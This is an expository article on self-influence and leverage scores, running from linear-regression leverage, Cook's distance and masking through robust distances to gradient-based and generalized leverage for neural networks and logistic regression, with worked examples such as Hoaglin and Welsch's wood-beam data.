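# Self-influence and leverage scores: how much a single training point shapes its own fit

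## What the score measures

Self-influence measures how strongly a single data point shapes a fitted model's prediction at that same point. Statisticians have used a version of it, called leverage, in linear regression for decades. Machine learning researchers now apply the same formula to neural networks, mostly to find mislabelled or memorised training examples, and more recently to estimate which examples an outsider could identify as training data.

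The score measures how much of a model's prediction at a training point comes from the point itself. Suppose a straight line fitted to 100 measurements passes very close to the last one. The other 99 may have put the line there on their own, or the last measurement may lie so far out that it pulled the line towards itself. The gap between the measurement and the line is small in both cases, so the gap alone can't show which happened. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, suggest imagining large changes to the measured value at the far end of the data. The line would follow those changes, but the same changes to a measurement in the crowded middle would barely move it.

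### Some terms

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the slope and intercept of a line. The residual at a training point is the observed value minus the fitted value. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In least-squares regression, it is the squared residual, often halved for convenience. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over all n training points.

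The gradient of a quantity, such as the model's output or its loss at one point, lists its rate of change with respect to each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, so it measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. The data constrain the parameters less tightly in directions where the curve is shallow, so one extra point can move them a long way.

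*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines data attribution as giving every training example a score for its importance to the model's output on some example of interest. The most direct score is the leave-one-out change, found by deleting one training point, refitting the model and comparing the outputs. Scoring n points this way takes n refits, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) rules out as too computationally demanding for large datasets, so most methods estimate the change from a single fit. In a table of these scores with the training points along both sides, the diagonal holds each point's self-influence. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) uses this layout for a neural network and calls the off-diagonal entries cross-influence.

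### The formula

Write φ(z) for the feature vector of a data point z, the list of numbers that represents z in the calculation. In linear regression φ(z) is just the inputs, with a constant 1 among them if the model has an intercept. In a neural network it is usually a gradient, either of the output or of the loss, with one entry per parameter. The vectors of the n training points go into one square matrix:

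Q = (1/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ) φ(zⱼ)ᵀ + λI

The diagonal of the first term holds the mean square of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The second term adds a constant λ, the damping, to the diagonal, so that Q still has a stable inverse when the training data leave some direction empty. The self-influence of z is then

SI(z) = φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z).

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, give these definitions for neural networks. They take φ from TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, which treats a trained network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients. (The letter Q in the TRAK paper stands for something else, a diagonal matrix built from the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct classes.)

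In a linear regression with inputs φ and λ = 0, the leverage of training point i is its self-influence divided by the number of training points, hᵢ = SI(zᵢ)/n. The two scores therefore rank training points identically but differ in value, so Li and colleagues' description of them as "mathematically equivalent" is correct only for rankings. *On Fast Leverage Score Sampling and Optimal Learning* (2018) keeps the 1/n explicit and extends the definition to any point, including those outside the training set. The factor matters when setting a threshold, because a self-influence of 9 in a training set of 1,000 points is a leverage of 0.009.

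When λ = 0, the Q⁻¹ in the formula keeps the score from depending on the units of the inputs. Without it, the formula would give φᵀφ, the squared length of the vector, and recording one input in centimetres instead of metres would multiply that input's contribution by 10,000. With Q⁻¹, the change of units cancels. If every φ becomes Aφ for some invertible matrix A, then Q becomes AQAᵀ, and φᵀAᵀ(AQAᵀ)⁻¹Aφ reduces to φᵀQ⁻¹φ.

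Statisticians know the operation as whitening, which *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) defines as a linear transformation that turns a random vector's covariance matrix into the identity. After whitening, the data vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Several transformations do this. The one to use here multiplies each vector by the inverse square root of the matrix, a choice that, according to *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015), also goes by the name Mahalanobis whitening. Let ψ(z) = Q⁻¹ᐟ²φ(z). With λ = 0, the average of ψψᵀ over the training points is Q⁻¹ᐟ² Q Q⁻¹ᐟ² = I, as required, and the squared length of ψ(z) is φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(z). So self-influence is the squared length of φ(z) after whitening. (Textbook whitening first subtracts the mean from the data. Q does not, and this has a consequence for what "distance" means below.)

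It helps to split the score by direction. Let e₁, e₂, … be the principal directions of the training data, which are perpendicular to one another, and let sₖ be the mean square of the data along eₖ. Then

SI(z) = Σₖ (eₖᵀφ(z))² / (sₖ + λ).

Each term is the squared component of the point along one direction, divided by how much the training data vary in that direction. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) applies this expression to pools of text and interprets sₖ as how often a kind of meaning occurs in the pool. If a candidate text has a large component along a direction that almost never occurs in the pool, the square of that component is divided by little more than λ, and the text's score rises sharply.

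### A two-dimensional example

Let λ = 0 and let Q be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.04. A training set split equally among the four positions (±2, ±0.2) has this Q, and its typical size is 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. The inverse of Q has diagonal entries 0.25 and 25, so the point (2, 0) scores 0.25 × 2² = 1, and the point (0, 0.6) scores 25 × 0.6² = 9.

| Point φ | Ordinary length | After whitening | Self-influence | Leverage, if one of 1,000 training points |
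|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.001 |
| (2, 0.2) | 2.01 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.002 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0, 3) | 9 | 0.009 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.009 |

The point (0, 0.6) is less than a third as long as (2, 0) but scores nine times as high, because the data vary little in its direction. It lies three times as far out as is usual along the second axis. A point on the first axis would have to be at (6, 0) to score as high. Changing the units doesn't change the score. If we measure the second feature in units a tenth of the size, the point becomes (0, 6), the second entry of Q becomes 4, and the score is still 36/4 = 9.

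Real features rarely line up with the axes, and the score can then reveal unusual points that looking at each feature separately would miss. Rotating the whole example anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives the two features the same typical size, about 1.42, and they now nearly always rise and fall together. The point (0, 0.6), which scored 9, moves to roughly (−0.42, 0.42). Both coordinates are small, and neither would stand out in a plot of a single feature. The score is still 9 because it is unusual for one feature to be up while the other is down.

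In the example, the larger entry of Q is 100 times the smaller. Li and colleagues measured the same ratio for gradient features of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, and found it was about 271,000. Two feature vectors of equal length can therefore differ in self-influence by about that factor, depending only on their directions.

### Distance from the data, and control over the fit

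People interpret the score in two ways. In the geometric interpretation, a high score means that a point is far from the rest of the data. This requires only the vectors, not labels or a fitted model. *Influence Sketching* (2016) gives two conditions for a high score, that the point lies far from the bulk of the sample and that much of its length runs along the minor principal directions. The text-selection method above relies only on the geometric interpretation, since no model has yet been trained on the candidates it scores.

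Because Q does not subtract the mean, the score measures distance from the origin rather than from the centre of the data. Suppose all the training inputs lie near 10, except for one at 0, and the model is a line forced through the origin. The input at 0 is the outlier, but its score is zero. Adding an intercept fixes this. With one input variable, the score becomes 1 plus the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations. The score still ignores how close a point is to its neighbours, so a point halfway between two tight clusters gets the lowest possible score, although nothing else lies near it.

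The other reading is that a high score marks a point whose own observed value largely determines the model's prediction there. This is exact in least-squares regression. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y the vector of observed values. The fitted values are X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so each is a weighted sum of the observed values. The weight of observation i in its own fitted value is xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. Since XᵀX = nQ, this weight equals SI(zᵢ)/n, the leverage. In the table above, raising the observed value at (0, 0.6) by one unit raises the fitted value there by 0.009, while the same change at (2, 0) raises the fitted value there by 0.001. When the leverage is 1, as Hoaglin and Welsch put it, the model in effect dedicates a parameter to the observation and fits it exactly. This reading also fits the example of the line through the origin. The line passes through the origin whatever value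 is observed at input 0, so the point has no control over the fit there and a score of zero is correct.

A point far from the other data tends to have more control over its own fit. If the other data hardly vary in some direction, they barely constrain the slope in that direction, and a point far out in that direction largely determines it. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive the exact relationship for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let h̄ be the square of the point's Mahalanobis distance from that distribution, which is its distance in standard deviations after accounting for correlations. The leverage in an actual sample is then hᵢ = h̄/(V + h̄), where V is a random quantity that averages n minus the number of input variables.

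With h̄ = 9, two inputs and 1,000 points, setting V to its average gives a leverage of about 0.009, which is the distance divided by n. With only 12 points, the leverage is 0.47, well below 9/12 = 0.75, because a training point contributes to Q and so increases it in the point's own direction. The ratio hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) measures the distance from the other points alone, and *Influence Sketching* notes that it ranks the points in the same order as hᵢ.

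Outside least squares, a point's distance and its control over its own fit are different quantities. Influence functions, the standard first-order estimate of the leave-one-out change, use the Hessian H where the distance formula uses Q. If g is the gradient of the loss at a training point, removing that point raises the loss there by roughly gᵀH⁻¹g/n. Koh and Liang used this effect to choose which training examples to check in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For linear regression with a loss of half the squared residual, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ, which is Q with λ = 0, so leverage is both a distance and a measure of control.

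Q and the Hessian differ even for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The Hessian weights each training point by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A point at p = 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99, while in Q they count the same. Park and colleagues dropped these weights from TRAK after finding that they made little difference to its estimates. That is reassuring, but it is an experimental result, and the math doesn't guarantee it in general.

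For neural networks, the match depends on further assumptions. When φ is the gradient of the loss, the average of φφᵀ is a form of the Fisher information matrix. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian in expectation if the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities. Real training labels don't come from the model, so in practice the two matrices only approximate each other. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead takes φ to be the gradient of the output and shows that the resulting score tracks the variance of the network's prediction, as leverage does in regression. This result assumes that the network is linear in its parameters near the trained solution and that the noise is equally strong at every input.

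The word "self-influence" is also confusing because many authors use it for the control reading without using this formula. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi et al., 2020) uses it for a training point's influence on its own loss, computed by summing products of gradients over training, without Q. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses it for the change in a model's predictions on an example when training includes or excludes that example. This quantity involves no feature vector, and measuring it directly requires training models both with and without the example.

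## Leverage in linear regression

In linear regression, a single fit gives the exact leave-one-out change for every training point. The calculation uses only the point's residual and leverage.

### The hat matrix

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the inputs, and let p be its number of columns, counting the column of 1s if the model has an intercept. Least squares chooses the coefficients b that minimize the squared length of y − Xb. At the minimum the gradient, −2Xᵀ(y − Xb), is zero, so XᵀXb = Xᵀy. As long as no column of X is a combination of the others, XᵀX has an inverse and b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The fitted values are then

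ŷ = Xb = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Hoaglin and Welsch credit the statistician John Tukey with the name "hat matrix", which comes from the fact that H turns y into ŷ, "y-hat". For a single point, the equation is

ŷᵢ = hᵢyᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼyⱼ.

H depends only on X, so the derivative of ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ is hᵢ, whatever the observed outcomes are. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) point out that the same inputs give the same leverages whether the outcome is economic mobility or sightings of Bigfoot. As before, self-influence with φ = x and λ = 0 is nhᵢ.

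### Bounds and the 2p/n rule

H is symmetric, and multiplying it by itself changes nothing, because the XᵀX in the middle of X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ cancels one of the inverses. (Fitting a line to values that already lie on a line returns the same values.) Comparing the i-th diagonal entries of H and H² gives

hᵢ = hᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼ².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so hᵢ ≥ 0. The sum is also at least hᵢ², so hᵢ ≥ hᵢ² and therefore hᵢ ≤ 1. If hᵢ = 1, every other hᵢⱼ in the row must be zero, and no other observation affects the fitted value at i.

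The leverages also have a fixed total. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and tr(AB) = tr(BA), so

Σᵢ hᵢ = tr(X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = tr(I) = p.

In a model with p coefficients, the leverages of the n points therefore sum to p and average p/n. In a balanced experiment, every point has the same leverage. For example, Hoaglin and Welsch find that in a table with R rows, C columns and one observation per cell, fitted with a row effect and a column effect, every cell has leverage (R + C − 1)/RC.

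For less tidy data, Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any point with hᵢ > 2p/n, which is twice the average. In terms of self-influence, the average is p and the rule becomes SI > 2p. They base this rule on experience. It can't flag anything when n ≤ 2p, since no leverage exceeds 1, so it is no use for undamped models with nearly as many parameters as examples. It also flags a smaller share of ordinary points as p grows. For a large Gaussian sample and a model with an intercept, SI − 1 roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom, so about 8% of ordinary points would exceed 2p when p = 3, but fewer than one in a million would when p = 100. Hoaglin and Welsch also give a more refined check for Gaussian inputs, based on the F distribution, which adjusts for p.

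### Distance from the mean

When the model has an intercept, H splits into two parts. Subtract its mean from each input column, and call the result X̃. The centred columns are perpendicular to the column of 1s, so

H = J/n + X̃(X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀ,

where J is the n × n matrix of 1s. The sample covariance matrix of the inputs is X̃ᵀX̃/(n − 1), so the diagonal of the second part holds squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean, divided by n − 1:

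hᵢ = 1/n + MDᵢ²/(n − 1).

SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* takes this relation from Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990). The relation implies that no point has leverage below 1/n, and that leverage ranks the points in the same order as their Mahalanobis distance (MD) from the mean. Multiplying leverage by n gives SI = 1 + MD² × n/(n − 1).

Since hᵢ ≤ 1, the relation also bounds the distance, MDᵢ² ≤ (n − 1)²/n. The distance is limited because the point itself contributes to the mean and spread used to measure it. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length, all between 6.25 and 6.34, in which someone records 6.31 as 63.1. The wrong value lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. For n = 5 the maximum distance is 4/√5, which is also about 1.79, so a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would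 never catch an error in five measurements, however large. If these five numbers were the inputs of a regression with an intercept, the wrong one would have a leverage of almost exactly 1, and a lone outlier is easy to see on the leverage scale because the maximum is known.

### Removing a point

Let ŷ₍ᵢ₎ be the prediction at xᵢ from a model fitted to the other n − 1 points. Now replace the observed yᵢ with ŷ₍ᵢ₎ and refit the model to all n points. The result is the leave-one-out model again, because that model already minimizes the squared error on the other points and has no error at all on the new one. So moving the observed value from yᵢ to ŷ₍ᵢ₎ moves the fitted value from ŷᵢ to ŷ₍ᵢ₎. Fitted values move at the rate hᵢ, which means that

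ŷᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎ = hᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎).

The leave-one-out residual yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎ is the ordinary residual rᵢ plus this shift. Solving for both gives

yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎ = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) and ŷᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎ = hᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

At a point with leverage hᵢ = 0.5, the ordinary residual rᵢ is half the error the model would make there if it were fit without the point. The change in the coefficients has a similar formula, b − b₍ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where b₍ᵢ₎ is the fit without point i. These formulas hold only when hᵢ < 1, because if hᵢ = 1, the remaining points don't determine a prediction at xᵢ.

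The influence function is a first-order estimate, so it omits the division by 1 − hᵢ and gives the change in the fit as hᵢrᵢ. The omission makes little difference at a leverage of 0.01, but at 0.6 the estimate is only 40% of the true change.

High leverage also makes a residual small by chance alone. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the residual at point i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), so residuals at different points aren't directly comparable. Studentised residuals correct for this. Hoaglin and Welsch use

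rᵢ* = rᵢ / (s₍ᵢ₎√(1 − hᵢ)),

where s₍ᵢ₎ is the estimate of σ from the fit without point i. Under Gaussian noise rᵢ* follows a t distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom. A second version, tᵢ, uses the estimate s from all the data instead. Both go by the name "studentised", depending on the author.

Leverage and residual give two numbers per point, and it isn't obvious which points to worry about when the two disagree. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed combining them:

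Dᵢ = (b − b₍ᵢ₎)ᵀXᵀX(b − b₍ᵢ₎) / (ps²) = (tᵢ²/p) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The numerator is the sum of the squared changes in all n fitted values when point i is removed. Cook uses the confidence region for the coefficients, the set of values consistent with the data, to interpret Dᵢ. If Dᵢ equals the median of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom, removing the point moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% region. Cook would like the estimate to stay well inside the 10% region whichever point is removed.

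In one of Cook's examples, a regression of US employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, the largest studentised residual is for 1956 and the largest leverage is for 1962. The largest Cook's distance is for 1951, which ranks high on both measures but first on neither. Removing 1951 moves the estimated coefficients to the edge of the 35% confidence region around the estimate from all the data.

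Cook's distance also doesn't show why a point is influential. A point with leverage 0.9 and tᵢ = 1 has the same distance as one with leverage 0.25 and tᵢ = 5.2. The first fits the model well but has unusual predictor values, while the second is probably an outlier in its observed value. Cook therefore recommends printing the components next to Dᵢ. Statisticians have proposed many other combinations, but Chatterjee and Hadi (1986) concluded in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression* that three measures and some plots are enough.

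### Ten wood beams

Hoaglin and Welsch predict the strength of ten wooden beams from their specific gravity (density relative to water) and moisture content. Counting the intercept, p = 3, so the average leverage is 0.3 and the 2p/n threshold is 0.6. The table shows the four most instructive beams, with Cook's distances and leave-one-out residuals calculated from Hoaglin and Welsch's figures using the formulas above.

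| Beam | Specific gravity | Moisture | Strength | Leverage | Residual | Leave-one-out residual | Studentised residual rᵢ* | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.441 | 8.9 | 11.51 | 0.604 | −0.17 | −0.42 | −0.96 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 11.1 | 11.14 | 0.418 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −3.25 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.604 | 8.8 | 13.13 | 0.417 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.528 | 9.9 | 12.60 | 0.148 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2.20 | 0.18 |

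Beam 4 has the highest leverage, although neither of its inputs is the most extreme in the data. Denser beams tend to be drier, but beam 4 is both light and dry. About 60% of any change in its measured strength would carry over to its fitted value. The entry of H linking beam 4 to beam 1 is −0.274, so raising beam 4's measured strength by one unit lowers the fitted strength of beam 1, on the opposite side of the data, by 0.274. Beam 4's studentised residual is unremarkable.

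Beams 1 and 3 have almost the same leverage, but beam 3 lies so close to the fitted plane that removing it would change almost nothing, while beam 1 has the largest studentised residual in the set. Beam 6 has a slightly larger raw residual than beam 1 in absolute value (0.45 against 0.44), but it has the lowest leverage of all ten beams, so removing it moves the fit at its own position by only 0.08, compared with 0.32 for beam 1.

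When the model is fitted to all ten beams, an extra unit of moisture lowers the predicted strength by 0.27. Without beam 1 the drop is 0.07, and without beam 4 it is 0.39. On Cook's scale, removing beam 1 moves the coefficients to the edge of roughly a 58% confidence region, and removing beam 4 moves them to the edge of a 29% one.

Hoaglin and Welsch call leverage and residuals complementary and say that "neither is sufficient by itself". A point with low leverage can have a large residual and still hardly affect the fit, and a point with high leverage can agree perfectly with the rest of the data. They recommend tagging any point whose leverage or studentised residual is significant at the 10% level, and then checking how much its removal would change the fit. Beams 1, 4 and 6 meet that standard. Three tags are less alarming given that twenty tests at the 10% level would produce about two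 by chance. The Carnegie Mellon University notes suggest dividing the significance level by the number of points tested, which here gives 1% for the residuals. Beam 1's residual has a p-value of just under 2%, so it would not be significant at that level.

Hoaglin and Welsch also warn against discarding points automatically. A point far from the others often carries the most information about some coefficient, and removing it makes the estimate less precise. The variance of the prediction at beam 4's position is 0.604σ² with beam 4 in the data. Without beam 4, it rises to hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) times σ², or about 1.53σ². They add that if the measurement is beyond doubt, a discrepant point may be a reason to question the model.

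Beam 1 is a good example of this. Hoaglin and Welsch were reluctant to keep beams 1 and 4 in the fit. Dalhousie University's *Leverage*, a set of course slides, instead keeps all ten beams and adds the square of moisture as a third input. This lowers the noise estimate s from 0.275 to 0.109. The published coefficients imply that beam 1's residual shrinks from −0.44 to −0.04, and its studentised residual from −3.25 to about −0.8. When both models are fitted to the other nine beams, the curved one predicts beam 1 to within 0.19, while the linear one misses by 0.76. With the extra term, beam 1 no longer looks like an outlier, though ten beams are too few to settle whether the relationship is really curved.

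The leverages change too, since X now has another column. Beam 1 overtakes beam 4 with a leverage of 0.766, and beam 6, which had the lowest leverage, rises to 0.616. No beam reaches the new threshold of 0.8. A point's leverage depends on the model's features, so changing them can change which points count as unusual.

### Identical points and masking

Everything so far removes one point at a time. This works badly when several unusual points lie close together. Suppose k rows of X are identical. Then hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ has the same value, h, for every pair among them, including each row paired with itself. The identity hᵢ = Σⱼ hᵢⱼ² contains k terms equal to h², and the other terms can't be negative, so

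h ≥ kh², and therefore h ≤ 1/k.

If a training set of n points contains k copies of the same point, each copy has a leverage of at most 1/k, which is 0.5 for two copies and 0.1 for ten. The corresponding limit on self-influence is n/k. The same effect matters for language models because their training text contains many near-duplicates.

A group of points can completely determine the slope of a fitted line even though each point's leverage is below the threshold. For example, if a line with an intercept is fitted to 20 points at x = 0 and k points at x = 10, it passes through the average of each group, so each far point has a leverage of 1/k. A single far point has leverage 1. Seven far points have leverage 0.143 each, which is below the 2p/n threshold of 4/27, or 0.148. If all seven have the same wrong observed value, the line goes straight through it and their residuals are zero. Their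 Cook's distances are also zero, because removing one of them leaves six others with the same value, and the line doesn't change.

Statisticians call it masking when outliers distort the fit so much that it no longer reveals them. Rousseeuw and Hubert also describe the reverse, swamping, in which the distorted fit makes good points look like outliers. Their example of masking plots light intensity against surface temperature for a cluster of 47 stars, with both on logarithmic scales. Most of the stars follow an upward-sloping band, but four giant stars lie far off to one side and are enough to give the least-squares line a downward slope. The giants' residuals are no larger than those of some ordinary stars, so a residual plot wouldn't expose them.

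Leverage is also subject to masking, because outliers contribute to XᵀX and so increase the spread against which they are measured. A standard test case is an artificial data set of 75 points with three inputs, in which the first 14 points lie far from the rest. *Hawkins-Bradu-Kass Data* (SAS Institute, 1999) lists the Mahalanobis distances, which the formula above converts into leverages. Points 1 to 10 have leverages between 0.060 and 0.087, below the 2p/n threshold of 0.107. These values are close to 1/14, or 0.071, the most that each of fourteen identical points could have. Point 53, an ordinary member of the main group, has a higher leverage than six of these ten outliers.

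Checking groups instead of single points would solve the problem in principle, but the number of groups grows too quickly. The 75 points contain more than 800 billion groups of ten. Unusual points tend to come in groups. For example, in the Carnegie Mellon notes' regression of economic mobility in American communities on the share of workers with short commutes, the ten communities with the largest Cook's distances are all in the Dakotas or Alaska.

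Rousseeuw and van Zomeren proposed measuring distance with a mean and covariance that the outliers can't distort. One way is to find the smallest ellipsoid that contains about half the points and take the centre and shape of the data from it. In the 75-point example, the first 14 points then have robust distances between 29.5 and 41.5, above the cut-off of 3.06, and no other point exceeds 2.5. A more recent choice, the minimum covariance determinant, uses the mean and covariance of the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

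The residuals must also come from a fit that a few bad points can't distort. Least trimmed squares fits the model by minimizing the sum of only the smallest squared residuals, for instance the smallest half, so a minority of bad points can have large residuals without affecting the result. On the star data, it recovers the upward slope and leaves the four giants far from the line.

Rousseeuw and van Zomeren plot these robust residuals against the robust distances, which separates the distant points into two kinds. Good leverage points lie far from the other inputs but close to the robust fit, and they make the coefficients more precise. Bad leverage points are far from both. In the 75-point data set, points 11 to 14 are good and points 1 to 10 are bad. A bad leverage point is not necessarily an error. The giant stars were measured correctly but are a different kind of star. Rousseeuw and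 Hubert treat a flag as a reason to investigate the point.

These methods also have drawbacks. The usual cut-off for the robust distances is a 97.5% quantile, so about one in forty clean Gaussian points exceeds it by design. The search also takes a lot of computation. The SAS analysis of the 75 points checked all 1,215,450 subsets of four, although faster approximate algorithms now exist. The minimum covariance determinant needs more points than dimensions and works best with at least five times as many. Above about 20 dimensions, Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods, such as first reducing the data to a few robust principal components. A neural network's gradient features have one entry per parameter, often millions, so the standard robust distances can't simply replace leverage there.

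## Two versions for neural networks: with and without the label

In linear regression, the feature vector φ is the list of inputs, x. A neural network's inputs, such as pixels, pass through many layers before they affect the output, so they are a poor guide to how the parameters respond. Neural network versions usually use a gradient as φ instead, a natural choice because in linear regression the gradient of the fitted value xᵀb with respect to the coefficients b is x. Either of two gradients can be used, and the resulting scores measure different things.

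Let f(x) be the model's output at input x, with gradient ∇f with respect to the parameters, and let ℓ be the loss at a single point, with gradient g. By the chain rule, g = (∂ℓ/∂f)∇f. If the loss is r²/2, where r = y − f(x) is the residual and y is the label, then g = −r∇f, so the loss gradient lies along the same line as the output gradient and is |r| times as long. A point that the model fits perfectly therefore has a loss gradient of zero, however unusual its input is.

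Setting φ = ∇f gives the output-gradient score, whose features don't use the label, and setting φ = g gives the loss-gradient score, which also depends on how badly the model fits the label. (From here on, H is the Hessian of the average training loss, not the hat matrix.)

### How a prediction responds to its own label

Leverage in linear regression is the derivative of a fitted value with respect to its own observed value. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Generalized Leverage Score for Scalable Assessment of Privacy Vulnerability*, turn this property into a definition for any differentiable model. Their Generalized Leverage Score (GLS) is

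GLSᵢ = ∂f(xᵢ)/∂yᵢ,

where f is the model after training. The label yᵢ affects the output only through the fitted parameters, so the task is to find out how far those parameters move.

At the minimum of the average loss, its gradient is zero. Now change yᵢ by a small amount dy. Only the i-th term of the average contains yᵢ, so the gradient changes by (1/n)(∂²ℓ/∂f∂y)∇f dy. The parameters must move by some dθ that brings the gradient back to zero, and a move of dθ changes the gradient by H dθ. Setting the sum of the two changes to zero gives

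dθ = −(1/n)(∂²ℓ/∂f∂y) H⁻¹∇f dy.

The output then moves by ∇fᵀdθ, so

GLSᵢ = −(1/n)(∂²ℓ/∂f∂y) ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f.

This technique is called implicit differentiation, and it assumes that training has reached a minimum where H has an inverse. For the loss r²/2 and for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, ∂²ℓ/∂f∂y is −1, so the score is ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f/n. This is the self-influence formula divided by n, with ∇f as the feature vector and H in place of Q.

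In linear regression, ∇f = x and H = XᵀX/n. The factors of n cancel, leaving xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, the ordinary leverage hᵢ. Using r² as the loss instead of r²/2 makes no difference, because it doubles both H and the mixed derivative.

For a network with squared loss, the Hessian has an extra part:

H = (1/n) Σⱼ (∇fⱼ∇fⱼᵀ − rⱼ∇²fⱼ).

The first part, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, equals Q with φ = ∇f and λ = 0. The second part involves the curvature of the output, which is zero in a linear model. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the damped Gauss–Newton matrix as a more robust substitute for the Hessian in deep learning. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, and the Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, but the damped Gauss–Newton matrix never does. With this substitution and squared loss, the GLS is exactly SI/n.

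In *Local Overfitting Control via Leverages* (2002), Monari and Dreyfus used this simplified version for small neural networks. They stack the output gradients zᵢ as the rows of a matrix Z and define the leverage of example i as hᵢ = zᵢᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹zᵢ. These leverages are the diagonal entries of a projection matrix, so they keep the bounds and fixed total of ordinary leverage. If the network were trained without example i, its residual there would be approximately rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where rᵢ is the residual when the example is included. This formula is exact in linear regression.

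They used these leverages to detect overfitting that the training error doesn't reveal. In one experiment, they trained a network with four hidden neurons on 50 noisy samples of the curve sin(x)/x, starting from 500 different sets of initial weights. In about 70% of the solutions, including the one with the lowest training error, the matrix Z lacked full rank, so the formula fails. For the others, they computed the ratio of the mean square of rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) to the ordinary mean squared error. It ranged from almost 1 to values so high that they had to plot the results on a logarithmic scale. The networks with the highest ratios fitted a few examples closely because those examples almost completely determined their own fit.

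A classifier with m classes has m outputs, so its GLS is an m × m matrix that records how each output responds to each entry of the label. Dorseuil and colleagues reduce the matrix to one number by taking its trace, and they find that two other summaries give similar results. If we treat only the last layer as trainable and use squared error as the loss, every output has the same score, which is the ordinary leverage in a regression on the features that feed into that layer. With cross-entropy, the classes affect each other's probabilities, so the formula no longer separates by output.

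### Leverage in logistic regression

Logistic regression is a good test of the general formula, because statisticians have had a leverage for it since Pregibon's work in 1981. The model's output is f = xᵀθ, and it converts this into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The gradient of the output is x, as in linear regression, but the Hessian is now XᵀWX/n, where W is the diagonal matrix with entries wⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The general formula therefore gives a GLS of xᵢᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹xᵢ for the output f. A small change in f changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so

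∂pᵢ/∂yᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹xᵢ.

Dorseuil and colleagues identify this as Pregibon's leverage. It is the leverage that ordinary least squares would give if each row xⱼ were multiplied by √wⱼ, so the values again lie between 0 and 1 and sum to the number of coefficients. (Their main text calls XᵀWX the Hessian, but their appendix includes the factor 1/n, which the general formula requires.)

The weights can reverse the usual link between distance and leverage. In a logistic model with a single input, no intercept and a coefficient of 1, a point's leverage is proportional to p(1 − p)x², compared with x² in linear regression.

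| Input x | Probability p | Linear leverage, relative to x = 1 | Logistic leverage, relative to x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 25 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 100 | 0.02 |

The logistic leverage peaks near x = 2.4 and then falls. At x = 10, the point is far from the rest of the data, but its predicted probability is already so close to 0 or 1 that a slight change to the label hardly moves it. Dorseuil and colleagues note that p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, on the boundary between the classes. The table shows that the leverage can peak some way from the boundary, because it also depends on the point's distance from the rest of the data.

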